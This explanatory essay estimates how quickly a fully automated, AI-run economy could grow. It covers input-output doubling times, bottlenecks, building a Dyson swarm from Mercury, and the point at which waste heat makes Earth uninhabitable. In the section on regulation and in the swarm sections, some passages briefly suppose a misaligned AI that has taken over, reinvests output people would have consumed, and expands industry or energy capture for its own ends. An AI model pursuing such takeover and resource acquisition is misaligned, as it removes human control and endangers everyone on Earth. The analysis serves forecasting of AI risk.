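An economy can reach this rate only if it makes goods in the right proportions. Suppose it made three machines and one unit of steel a year, which would require a stock of 3.5 machines and 2.5 units of steel. The stock of steel would grow by only 40 per cent a year, so some of the extra machines would stand idle for lack of steel. An economy that kept to these proportions could grow by no more than 0.4 a year and would take at least 1.7 years to double.

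Real industries also use up materials and wear out equipment. If x is the list of every industry's output, then on the fastest path

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where Ax is the output that industries use up in production, Dx is the output that replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the output that adds new equipment. B records how much equipment each unit of yearly output ties up. Von Neumann's growth rate is the value of g that satisfies the equation for some mix of outputs that are all positive. In the example, A and D are zero.

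Applying this method to the US tables, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Today's economy grows much more slowly, even though growth in capital has been the largest source of US economic growth over the long term, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA 2026). A new factory today is of little use without workers to run it, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces old equipment. An economy that could manufacture its workers could put far more of its output into growth.

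The table shows how each additional cost lengthens the doubling time, calculated from the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Cost added | Doubling time with plants run as they are now (years) | Doubling time with plants staffed around the clock (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
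| Costlier mining and replacing fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Construction delays here average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The last row uses a standard economic model of how much people save. Binder's essay gives a faster rate, at which an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. Any of these rates would be extraordinary for a whole economy. Davidson's earlier report for Open Philanthropy used "explosive growth" to mean growth of 30 per cent a year, which doubles the world economy every two to three years.

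Robots add little to the doubling time because they would be cheap compared with the labour they replace. If a $30,000 robot worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder claims in his essay that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. But in his own series, that increase raises the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years if plants run around the clock.

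Chips could also cause delays that don't appear in their price. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that factories for advanced chips are so complex and slow to build that they might limit everything else. Binder was sceptical, because chips make up a small share of the capital that growth requires. But he admitted he had not looked into it in detail, and the tables might not show a bottleneck within a larger industry.

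Scarce materials would slow growth only slightly, at least at first. Mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, so it could become much more expensive without greatly slowing the economy. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne of metal. He finds that costlier metals would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Aluminium could also replace copper in most electrical uses.

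Oil is a greater problem, because building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. A fully electric economy running on solar or nuclear power would take about 1.5 years to double, compared with 0.9 years for one that could keep burning fossil fuels.

Metals could become a serious constraint later. Once the economy had grown tenfold, after little more than three doublings, copper miners would be working ores with about 0.15 per cent copper. Below about 0.1 per cent, most copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Waste heat also limits how much industry can grow on Earth, but industry could escape that limit by moving into space.

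### Why the first doubling would take years

The doubling times in the table apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. Today's economy produces too many services and consumer goods, much as the invented economy produced too many machines. To reach the fastest rate, the United States would have to raise construction from about 5 per cent of output to 20 per cent, and machinery from about 1 per cent to 17 per cent.

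In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models this transition while keeping consumption at or above its present level. Machinery and metal production can double within months because both start from a low level. Electricity takes longest because it is already a large industry and power stations require a lot of equipment. If the economy saves half its output and construction takes half a year, electricity production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. If the economy saves 30 per cent and construction takes a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Demolishing existing buildings to reuse their parts would save a few months at most, because people still need most of the buildings and houses contain little that a factory could use.

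The start of an industrial explosion might therefore look like an investment boom. Binder expects companies to compete for machinery and construction workers, which would push up the price of physical goods. Factories might even employ more people for a while. If a software takeoff lasted only a few months, superintelligence could exist for several years before industry doubled, unless it quickly found much better ways to produce things.

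Businesses might also be slow to adopt robots. Binder replies that this would only postpone the explosion, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He adds that generative AI has already spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. A delay of a few years matters more to people who want time to react, because it could double the time between human-level AI and the first doubling of industry.

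Governments could prevent an industrial explosion by law. Binder thinks they would struggle to keep a ban in place, because a country that allowed robots would soon be far richer and better armed than one that banned them. To prevent this, all countries would have to stop one another from building or importing the technology. This is a prediction about politics, and the input-output tables can't confirm it. It also applies only while humans are in charge. A misaligned AI that had already taken over would face no regulators, and it could reinvest output that people would otherwise have consumed.

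### What if machines can't do everything?

This section has so far assumed that machines can do all the work. The economists Jones and Tonetti modeled an economy in which automation spreads but people still do some tasks. Growth accelerates, but "remarkably" slowly, because the automated tasks are poor substitutes for the remaining ones. If robots could do everything in a factory except inspect the finished goods, the number of inspectors would limit output. Jones and Tonetti call tasks like inspection weak links.

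Binder answers that workers who lose other jobs could do the inspecting. If people had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. That is a little over four doublings, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. His argument works best for tasks people can learn quickly. If the task were repairing equipment in a chip factory, very few of the displaced workers could do it, so the shortage would begin much sooner.

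Both arguments imply that growth would eventually slow if any essential task still needed humans, so the disagreement is mainly about how long such tasks would remain. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds that standard economic models predict accelerating growth once machines replace all labour, but warns that bottlenecks other than labour, which those models leave out, may also limit growth today.

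Demand could limit growth. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader wondered who would buy a car every other day. This is not much of an obstacle for the first few doublings. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Growth beyond that would need another source of demand. Rival countries could keep building weapons, or an AI could want more industry for its own purposes.

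### Could industry double in weeks?

Binder's one-year figure assumes the production methods of 2017, which companies chose because workers were expensive and had to be present. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he considers how cheap robot labour would change those methods. The economy could do without offices and driver's cabs, and it could return to some older methods, since a steel mill from 1947 needed more workers but less machinery for each tonne of steel.

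Equipment would not have to last as long either. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine. The machine would do most of its work after it had become a negligible part of the economy, so builders would do better with a cheaper machine that wore out sooner. Binder estimates that changes like these would give a doubling time of four to eight months.

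Construction delays become more important at this pace. Suppose that equipment could reproduce itself at a rate *a* if new plants opened immediately, but that each plant takes *L* years to build. The plants that open today come from output of *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate g must therefore satisfy

g = a × e^(−gL)

With a half-year delay, a rate of *a* = 1 produces growth of 0.70 a year. Doubling *a* to 2 raises growth only to 1.13. As equipment becomes more productive, further improvement depends more on faster construction.

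Energy also limits growth. The *energy payback time* of a solar panel is the time it takes to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. An economy that ran entirely on panels with a payback time of one year could not sustain growth above 100% a year, compounded continuously. Even if nothing else used energy, it would need at least 0.69 years, or about eight months, to double. The same reasoning applies to other goods. A steel industry, for example, can't grow faster than it can produce the steel for its own plants.

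Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them, but most of their material is there to make them last for decades. Binder designed a system that would last only one year. Its panels are thin sheets of plastic film with a light-absorbing layer. Robots would roll them out over the ground and fix them with steel staples. Iron-air batteries would store power for the night. The whole system, including 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days.

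The system could not double quite that quickly in practice, because the factories that make it also take energy to build and materials take time to move. Epoch AI reports that it could double in a matter of weeks. The light-absorbing layer requires a type of solar cell that nobody yet manufactures at scale, so even this design needs some further engineering.

If Binder's design worked, energy would no longer prevent industry from doubling in weeks, but the production of robots and chips still might. They need longer supply chains and more precise manufacturing than plastic film and steel, and Binder has not made a comparable design for them.

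### From possible to likely

We can't tell from these calculations how probable an industrial explosion is. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, complained that his analyses show that such an explosion is possible but give very little indication of its likelihood. The complaint is correct, and Binder partly concedes it in his own series, where he writes that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. His results apply only if AI can do all the work and whoever controls the economy chooses to reinvest a large part of its output.

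Denain and Ho of Epoch AI argue more generally that forecasters of advanced AI have largely neglected to examine how much the difficulty of a technology limits the speed of its development. They cite the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a population of superhuman AI systems to need only a year or two to develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. Her prediction assumes that AI will become extremely capable, which Denain and Ho find plausible, and that enough capable workers could develop almost any technology in a couple of years. But a nuclear weapon is much harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work, so forecasts need to estimate how difficult each technology is.

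Denain and Ho want researchers to choose one technology, define it precisely, and specify how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control. The researchers would then estimate how long those workers would need. The only public example Denain and Ho could think of was Binder's solar design. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the same neglect in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, asking why the industrial explosion gets about 1 per cent of the attention that the intelligence explosion does.

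Engineering forecasts of this kind have sometimes worked. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successful examples and a full list of past attempts might look much worse.

The method is also easier to apply to human-level experts than to superintelligence, whose abilities nobody can describe in advance. Denain and Ho suggest starting with a billion AI systems that each match the best human experts. If these systems could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, people who expect superintelligence to do it would have to explain which further abilities would make it possible.

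## How would a Dyson swarm be built, and how long would it take?

One older estimate comes close to the kind of forecast that Denain and Ho want. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated that a civilization could take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm in about three decades. They were writing about why nobody has seen any aliens. To show that a civilization could easily send probes to other galaxies, they needed a plausible way for it to get enough power.

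Armstrong and Sandberg based their estimate on the assumptions that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and that machines will be able to do any task people can do. They thought such machines might arrive in the next few millennia. The three decades start only once those machines exist, so the estimate doesn't give a date for a swarm.

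### Taking Mercury apart

Mercury is close to the Sun and has weak gravity. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a swarm made mostly of huge, light mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. A sphere at Mercury's average distance from the Sun has an area of about 4.2 × 10^22 square metres. If half the planet's mass went into mirrors covering that area, they would weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. That is more than enough, since the mirrors could be films a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts.

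Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power mining machines and mass drivers, which are electromagnetic launchers that throw the mined rock into space. Factories turn the rock into collectors and place them in orbit around the Sun. The collectors then beam power back to Mercury to launch more rock.

The paper assumes that a third of the sunlight reaching the collectors becomes usable power on Mercury. It assumes that a tenth of this power lifts material off the planet, and that the rest goes into processing or is lost. It also assumes that half of the mined rock is suitable for making collectors, and that turning this rock into a working collector takes five years.

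Power first rises in five-year steps, as each batch of collectors starts work, and then grows exponentially. Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. On the paper's assumptions, turning the last of this material into collectors would take another five years, so the complete swarm would take about 36 years.

### Energy is cheap once the swarm has started

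Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10^30 joules. Humanity would take nearly three billion years to use that much energy at its present rate, while the Sun emits it in under 80 minutes. No power station on Earth could contribute noticeably, so the swarm has to supply the energy for its own construction as it grows.

With Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies, a complete swarm would spend a thirtieth of the Sun's output on lifting material, enough to lift a second Mercury in about 40 hours. Each collector would supply a small share of that power and need to lift only the same share of the material, so it could lift the raw material for its own replacement in the same 40 hours. The factories would then take five years to turn that material into a collector.

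The finishing date depends on both the number of growth cycles and how long each one takes. Armstrong and Sandberg write that the details are "not all that important", because exponential growth needs only a small number of cycles. That is true of the number of cycles, but construction delays also affect their length. In the equation for these delays from the previous section, g = a × e^(−gL), a payback time of 40 hours gives an *a* of about 222 a year. With a delay *L* of five years, the growth rate *g* is only 1.07 a year, which doubles the swarm every eight months. Making the collectors twice as efficient would double *a* but raise *g* only to 1.19.

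The next table uses a simplified version of the paper's model, in which every kilogram takes the same energy to lift. This version gives 33 years with the original assumptions, close to the paper's 31.

| Change to the assumptions | Years to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Collectors half as efficient | 37 |
| 100 times as many solar panels at the start | 28 |
| Delay of 10 years instead of 5 | 58 |
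| Delay of 2.5 years | 19 |
| Delay of 1 year | 9 |

The result depends most on the five-year delay, which is a guess. The paper's only support for it is that five years is much longer than the 88 days Mercury takes to orbit the Sun. Superintelligent engineers might shorten the delay a great deal, so three decades is not a lower limit.

Going from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's output takes 44 doublings. With the paper's other assumptions unchanged, completing them faster would require a shorter delay between mining and a working collector. The last column below, calculated from the same equation, gives the longest delay that would allow each pace.

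| Doubling time | Time for 44 doublings | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 44 years | 8.3 years |
| One month | 3.7 years | 4.7 months |
| One week | 10 months | 18 days |

To double every week, the machines would have to refine the rock, make the collectors and move them into position within 18 days. That leaves little time to spread the collectors around the Sun, since Mercury takes 88 days to complete one orbit. If these steps took 88 days in total, the machines in the simplified model would dismantle Mercury in three years. Building a swarm within a year of superintelligence would require a different design or a much larger industry at the start.

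### Why other estimates differ

The model's only limit on mining is power, an assumption that holds only if diggers and launchers multiply as fast as the collectors. In its last four years, Mercury would lose more than a thousand times the mass of the Great Wall of China every second. *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres* (Carrigan, 2008) puts the wall's mass at about 10^12 kilograms.

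Jack Smith's *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* illustrates what happens when launchers don't keep up. Smith estimates that people could build a swarm from Martian material in about fifty years, but his swarm is very different from Armstrong and Sandberg's. It consists of 5.5 billion mirrors orbiting Mars, which reflect sunlight to power stations on the ground. They would supply Earth with the 18.5 terawatts that humanity used in 2019, about 20 trillion times less than the Sun's output. (The abstract gives the swarm's efficiency as 0.74 to 2.77 per cent "of the Sun's" output. Smith's calculation shows that this is the share of the sunlight striking the mirrors that would reach Earth as electricity.)

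Smith chose Mars because it is cooler than Mercury and easier to reach, even though a collector there must be 23 times larger to catch the same power. In his model, a mass driver launches one satellite every five seconds. With one mass driver, the swarm is still short of its target after 125 years. If another driver is added every year and 90 per cent of the power stays on Mars for construction, the swarm reaches the target in 47 years.

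This growth is much slower than exponential. When the number of launchers rises by one a year, the number of satellites grows with the square of time. A swarm 20 trillion times more powerful would therefore take about 4.5 million times as long, or about 200 million years. Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable is possible only if machines also build the launchers and the machines that make them.

Carrigan expects construction to take "much longer" than a thousand years, but he is describing a sphere with the mass of Jupiter, about 6,000 times that of Mercury. Dyson estimated that building such a sphere would take as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years, and the builders would at first capture almost none of that output. Carrigan also compares the project to cathedrals and the Great Wall, but these are poor guides to the speed of automated construction. The energy requirement is harder to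 avoid, since it applies to any builder that depends on sunlight, however intelligent. But an AI that wanted power rather than living space would not need a layer of material several metres thick.

### Parts that have to come from Earth

In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, Shubov (2021) imagines a factory on the Moon, Mercury, Mars or an asteroid that uses local material to enlarge itself. He measures its growth in doublings rather than years. After about 50 doublings, it would become a civilization with 10^19 tons of structures and machinery, producing 3 × 10^24 watts of electricity, less than 1 per cent of the Sun's output. He expects a factory that doubles in under a year to become a large colony within two decades.

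Nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself completely. Shubov thinks this may need technology far beyond present knowledge, so he proposes an easier version. Astronauts or remote operators would guide his factory, which would make simple parts and machines and import the most complicated equipment from Earth.

Imports from Earth are manageable for a small colony but not for a Dyson swarm. Supplying just 1 per cent of the final mass of Shubov's swarm from Earth would take a quadrillion rocket deliveries of 100 tons each. Long before imports reached that scale, the colony would have to make its own chips, bearings and precision tools, and the machines that produce them.

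AI might help more with the design than with the supply chain. Shubov estimates that designing the system that shapes and assembles parts could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years. A billion AI systems, each as good as a human expert, would do that much work in less than a day. But some of the work is experimental, and more AI systems wouldn't shorten a ten-month test of whether a furnace survives on Mercury.

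### Getting rid of the heat

Heat may be a bigger obstacle to dismantling Mercury than Armstrong and Sandberg allow for. They mention the problem of cooling the planet's core, but their model doesn't limit how quickly Mercury can lose heat. In a vacuum, a surface can lose heat only by radiating it.

By a rough calculation, lifting half of Mercury's mass off the planet over four years would take an average of about 7 × 10^21 watts. Under the paper's assumptions, processing and losses would take nine times as much power as the lifting. If all this extra power turned into heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 11,000 kelvin to radiate it away, which is nearly twice the temperature of the Sun's surface and too hot for any machine to work.

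The builders could refine the rock in space, where radiators can spread over a much larger area, but the launchers would still be on the planet. If they lost only a tenth of the launch energy as heat, Mercury's surface would reach about 3,600 kelvin, twice the melting point of iron. The departing rock could carry away some of the heat, but the launchers would still need to be extremely efficient or run more slowly.

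A better solution is to use less of Mercury. If half of one hundredth of the planet's mass were made into mirrors, they could cover the whole sphere with a layer 0.005 millimetres thick. That is several times thicker than the film Armstrong and Sandberg describe, although the struts would have to be very light. Even then, launching half of the material in four years with the same losses would heat the surface to about 1,300 kelvin. Dismantling all of Mercury in three decades therefore looks doubtful, but building a thin swarm on a similar timescale is more plausible.

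The collectors have to lose heat too. Shubov describes a turbine that turns about 14 per cent of its heat into electricity, so its radiator must shed about six watts of heat for every watt generated. Hotter radiators can be much lighter, because the mass needed falls with the fourth power of temperature, but they make it harder to run the engine efficiently. Radiators add to the mass of each collector but don't prevent a swarm from being built.

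### Collisions

A finished swarm would contain billions of objects moving at tens of kilometres a second. If two collide, their fragments can destroy other objects, creating more fragments, until the whole swarm is dust. The same process threatens the growing number of satellites around Earth, as *Dust to Dust* (2026) points out.

Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated that the average time before a collector is hit is roughly its orbital period divided by the fraction of the sky that the swarm covers. For a complete swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, with collectors on random orbits, he gets about two months. Some of the billions of collectors would collide much sooner, and in his simulations the fragments multiply so fast that the swarm could break up within days. If the swarm covered only 1 per cent of the sky, the average collector would go about 16 years before being hit.

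Even if builders chose the orbits carefully, any two circular orbits of the same size around the Sun would intersect unless they lay in the same plane. Lacki suggests placing collectors in narrow belts, each slightly farther out than the last and tilted at a slightly different angle. Neighbouring collectors would then move in almost the same direction, so any collisions would be gentle at first. This arrangement leaves most of the available space empty.

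The gravity of planets and the uneven push of sunlight would gradually spread even orderly belts until they crossed. Lacki expects most abandoned swarms to be destroyed within a few million years.

An AI that was still running its swarm could correct the orbits, perhaps without fuel, because a collector can steer by reflecting sunlight in a chosen direction. Lacki calculates that a collector weighing a tonne per square metre, at Earth's distance from the Sun, could change its speed by 0.14 kilometres a second every thousand years. That may be enough, since the disturbances take tens of thousands of years to build up. By the same formula, mirrors as light as Armstrong and Sandberg's, orbiting at Mercury's distance, could change their speed by more than 0.14 kilometres a second in one year.

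Collisions are therefore a maintenance problem for a competent builder. They also make a dense swarm dangerous to fight over, because an attack that disabled guidance on enough collectors could turn them into debris that destroys the rest.

Lacki raises the more drastic option of keeping a swarm stable by removing the planets that disturb it. Breaking up a planet like Earth would take only as much energy as the Sun emits in a few days. But collectors can steer using sunlight, so an AI would have little reason to remove planets for stability alone.

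### Solar-powered computers in orbit

Lacki regards today's satellite constellations as the earliest stages of a swarm around a planet. Several companies now want to put AI data centres in orbit, where sunlight is stronger than on the ground and, in suitable orbits, almost continuous.

The first hardware was tiny. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in data centres on Earth. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, less than many electric kettles.

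The plans are far larger. In the same month, Google announced that it intended to launch two test satellites by early 2027, as a first step towards networks of satellites carrying its own AI chips. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Even with permission, SpaceX would still have to fund, build and launch them.

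The largest of these plans, SpaceX's million satellites, would supply 10^11 watts if each satellite produced 100 kilowatts. That is about half a per cent of humanity's present energy use, and it would take another 52 doublings to reach the output of the Sun. All of this hardware would come from factories on Earth, so launching more of it would not show that machines can mine and manufacture in space.

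### How much of a swarm is enough?

An AI could benefit from a swarm before finishing it. The next table shows the stages of the simplified Mercury model, from the first square kilometre of panels to the last collector.

| Usable power equal to | Watts | Years from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's present energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 10.5 |
| All the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^17 | 18 |
| A thousandth of the complete swarm | 1.3 × 10^23 | 31 |
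| The complete swarm | 1.3 × 10^26 | 38 |

The years depend heavily on the five-year delay and don't account for the problem of heat, but the order would be the same in any swarm that grew exponentially. To match humanity's energy use, an AI would need about 6,600 square kilometres of collectors near Mercury's orbit, equal to a square roughly 80 kilometres on each side. With a thousandth of the complete swarm, it would have more than six billion times as much power as people use today.

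How much of the swarm an AI would need depends on its goal. Armstrong and Sandberg's goal is to launch small self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach, and they estimate that a complete swarm would have to run for at most six hours to do this. A thousandth of the swarm could do it in about eight months. An AI that wanted a secure power supply, or more computing power than all its rivals, might also have enough early in construction. One that wanted as much computing power as possible would keep adding collectors until it ran out of sunlight or material.

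"Building a Dyson sphere first" can mean anything from building a few thousand square kilometres of mirrors to capturing almost all the Sun's light. In the Mercury model, the second stage comes 27 years after the first, and the swarm gains 99.9 per cent of its final power in the last six or seven of those years.

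## At what stage of the build-out would Earth stop being habitable?

Nobody lives on Mercury, so a swarm could grow there for years without harming anyone. But most of the earlier industry would probably be on Earth, and nearly all the energy it used would become heat. If that industry kept doubling its energy use on Earth, the planet would become too hot for people after about 10 of the 44 doublings between present energy use and the Sun's full output.

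### How waste heat warms a planet

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the heat released by human energy use at about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. Outside large cities, waste heat hardly matters today. After six doublings, waste heat would be about 2.6 watts per square metre, close to what those gases trap now, and after ten it would be about 41.

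A planet's temperature is steady when it radiates as much heat as it receives. Earth absorbs an average of 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, and the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin. If industry adds Q watts per square metre, the average surface temperature therefore rises from today's 288 kelvin (15°C) to

T = 288 × (1 + Q/238)^(1/4)

When Q is 41, the expression in brackets is 1.17 and its fourth root is about 1.04. Earth warms by about 4 per cent of 288 kelvin, or 12°C.

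This is probably an underestimate, because the equation ignores changes in the atmosphere. Warmer air holds more water vapour, for example, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam compared their equation with a climate simulation of industrial regions that give off 1.2 watts per square metre. The equation gives about 0.36°C of warming, and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54°C.

People would be in danger long before the oceans boiled. Balbi and Lingam cite ecological models in which rapid warming of about 6°C causes biodiversity to collapse worldwide, because the loss of some species leads to the loss of others. Warming of about 12°C could make large parts of the planet uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. Sweating no longer cools people when the air is too hot and humid.

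If Earth warmed by about 42°C, it would enter what climate scientists call a moist greenhouse. Water vapour would rise high into the atmosphere, where sunlight would split it and the hydrogen would escape into space. The oceans would take millions of years to disappear this way, but nearly everyone would be dead before the process began.

The next table uses Balbi and Lingam's equation to count the doublings to each stage.

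| Stage | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming (°C) | Doublings from today | Time at one doubling a year | Time at one doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat matches today's greenhouse forcing | 2.6 | 0.8 | 6 | 6 years | 6 months |
| Biodiversity may collapse | 20 | 6 | 9 | 9 years | 9 months |
| Large regions are too hot for people | 41 | 12 | 10 | 10 years | 10 months |
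| Earth starts losing its water | 170 | 42 | 12 | 12 years | 12 months |
| Oceans reach boiling point | 430 | 85 | 13.5 | 13.5 years | 13.5 months |
| Energy use equals the Sun's output | – | – | 44 | 44 years | 3.7 years |

These times are measured from when energy use starts doubling at the stated pace. If the first two doublings took six to seven years, as they do for electricity in Binder's model, and later ones took a year each, large regions would become too hot after about 15 years.

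The oceans would delay the warming a little, since water takes a long time to heat up. By a rough calculation that counts only the top 70 metres of the sea, the delay would be about one year if energy use doubled yearly, and about four months if it doubled monthly. The land, where people and most factories are, would warm sooner.

### Would industry really grow that much on Earth?

With slower growth, Earth would become uninhabitable later, but still before energy use equalled the Sun's output. Balbi and Lingam assume that energy use has grown steadily since 1800, and find that at about 1 per cent a year a planet like Earth stops being habitable within roughly a thousand years. Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, uses a rate of 2.3 per cent, close to that of the past century. At that rate, Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years, and energy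 use would equal the Sun's output after 1,300 years.

Murphy, a physicist, did the calculation to show that extrapolating past growth is absurd. He thinks the economy will stop growing long before waste heat becomes a serious problem, partly because past growth depended on a rising population and on fossil fuels that will run out. Machines that build machines would remove the need for more people, but they would still need energy and materials. A shortage of metals might slow the machines down. They could extract copper from ordinary rock, but this would produce far more heat per tonne of metal than extracting it from ore.

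The economist Wim Naudé applies the same physics to superintelligence. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, a discussion paper, assumes that world output grows by 35 per cent a year once superintelligence exists and that energy use, starting from 18 terawatts, grows nine-tenths as fast. Taking boiling oceans as the lethal limit, he finds that the economy would reach it about 30 years after the invention of superintelligence. (The abstract says 26 years because the paper multiplies 0.35 by 0.9 and gets 0.35 instead of 0.315.)

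Naudé acknowledges that people would die well before the oceans boiled. On his assumptions, energy use doubles every 2.2 years, so 12°C of warming would come after about 22 years. That date depends almost entirely on his assumed growth rate of 35 per cent and on whether all the extra energy is used on Earth.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that AI could at first reduce waste heat by making industry more efficient, for instance by planning better routes for cargo ships. Cheaper production would then increase demand, and an AI-run economy could expand until it overheated the planet. In their sketch, this happens when AI manages ten times as much production as humans do now.

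They give no figure for the planet's limit, however, and the point where their curve crosses it is only an illustration. At today's energy use per unit of output, ten times human production would release about 0.4 watts per square metre, far too little to overheat Earth. The savings they describe are also small compared with later growth. Even if AI eliminated all the heat from today's economy, that would save only 0.04 watts per square metre. Making the new industry ten times as efficient would help more, but would delay each threshold by little more than three doublings of output.

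### Solar panels, sunshades and moving into space

Solar panels can add heat to Earth, because a dark panel absorbs some sunlight that the ground would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's most favourable case, with black panels that convert sunlight perfectly, each watt of power adds 0.3 watts of heat, since Earth would otherwise have reflected 30 per cent of that sunlight. Zhu and Zhu call solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" because they only redirect energy that Earth already receives from the Sun, but this is not quite right for solar panels.

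Real panels convert much less. If a black panel turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, the same reasoning would give 1.2 watts of extra heat for each watt of electricity. The actual figure would be lower, since much of the reflected sunlight bounces off clouds, which panels on the ground wouldn't change. Over a dark surface such as the sea, panels would add very little heat. Even if black panels absorbed all the sunlight that reaches Earth, they would warm it by about 27°C, which is less than the moist greenhouse requires.

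An industry that ran on solar panels would compete with people for farmland before it overheated them. Naudé cites another calculation by Murphy, in which energy use grows by 1.8 per cent a year and solar panels would have to cover all land within 250 to 300 years, after energy use had doubled about seven times.

Power stations in orbit could avoid this heating, and they could grow into a shell of satellites around Earth. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) favours a band of solar satellites in geostationary orbit, where each satellite stays above the same point on the equator, and claims that it would eliminate the unwanted heating. It would do so only if industry used the power in orbit, because any power the satellites beamed down would add to the heat Earth already gets from sunlight.

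A sunshade in space could offset some of the heat. To cancel 41 watts per square metre, it would have to block about 17 per cent of Earth's sunlight, requiring a screen nearly the size of North America. The screen would have to expand as industry grew, and by the time waste heat had doubled between 12 and 13 times, it would have to block all sunlight to keep Earth cool. At one doubling a year, even a perfect sunshade would postpone dangerous heat by less than three years, and crops would get less light throughout.

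Moving industry off Earth is the only one of these measures that could let it keep growing for long. Balbi and Lingam see three possible futures for a civilization whose energy use grows exponentially: it makes its planet uninhabitable, stops growing or expands into space.

### Collectors between Earth and the Sun

Once industry had moved into space, its waste heat would no longer warm Earth directly. The swarm would then become the main danger, because its collectors could block sunlight or send extra heat towards Earth.

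In the Mercury model, the collectors orbit between Earth and the Sun. If they were spread evenly over 1 per cent of a sphere around the Sun, Earth would absorb about 2.4 watts less sunlight per square metre. This change is about as large as today's greenhouse forcing, but it would cool the planet. At 10 per cent coverage, the loss would be 24 watts per square metre, enough to cool Earth by up to 7.5°C. Infrared from the collectors would reduce the cooling.

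These effects come late in the build-out, because a swarm that doubles steadily reaches 1 per cent coverage fewer than seven doublings before it is complete. At one doubling a year, Earth would have nearly normal sunlight for the first 37 of the 44 years.

A complete inner swarm would end daylight, but Earth wouldn't necessarily freeze. If the swarm used all the power it collected, for computing, for example, Earth would receive as much energy as it does now, but as infrared, which plants can't use. By a rough calculation, Earth's average temperature would be about 5°C. This is colder than today because the greenhouse effect depends on sunlight passing through the air and warming the ground, and the air would absorb most of the swarm's infrared. If the builders sent a third of the power out of the solar system, the average would fall to about −20°C. In either case, nearly all plants would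 die, and people would need artificial light to grow food.

### A shell outside Earth's orbit

A shell outside Earth's orbit would not block the Sun, but it would trap heat around the planet. A complete shell can lose heat only from its outer surface, and it has to lose as much as the Sun produces. Sandberg, in *Dyson Sphere FAQ*, gives its temperature as

T = (E / (4π r² η σ))^(1/4)

where E is the Sun's output, r is the shell's radius, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and η measures how well the surface radiates, with a value of 1 for a perfectly black one. A black shell at Earth's distance from the Sun would settle at about 394 kelvin (121°C). At twice that distance it would be about 278 kelvin (5°C).

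The inner surface would be at least as hot and would radiate towards Earth from every direction. A shiny inner surface wouldn't prevent this, because infrared would keep bouncing around the inside until something absorbed it, an effect Wright includes in his account of the physics. Earth could not stay cooler than the shell around it, so a complete shell just outside its orbit would heat it to at least 121°C. With a shell twice as far from the Sun, sunlight and infrared together would give Earth an average temperature of about 45°C, even without a greenhouse effect.

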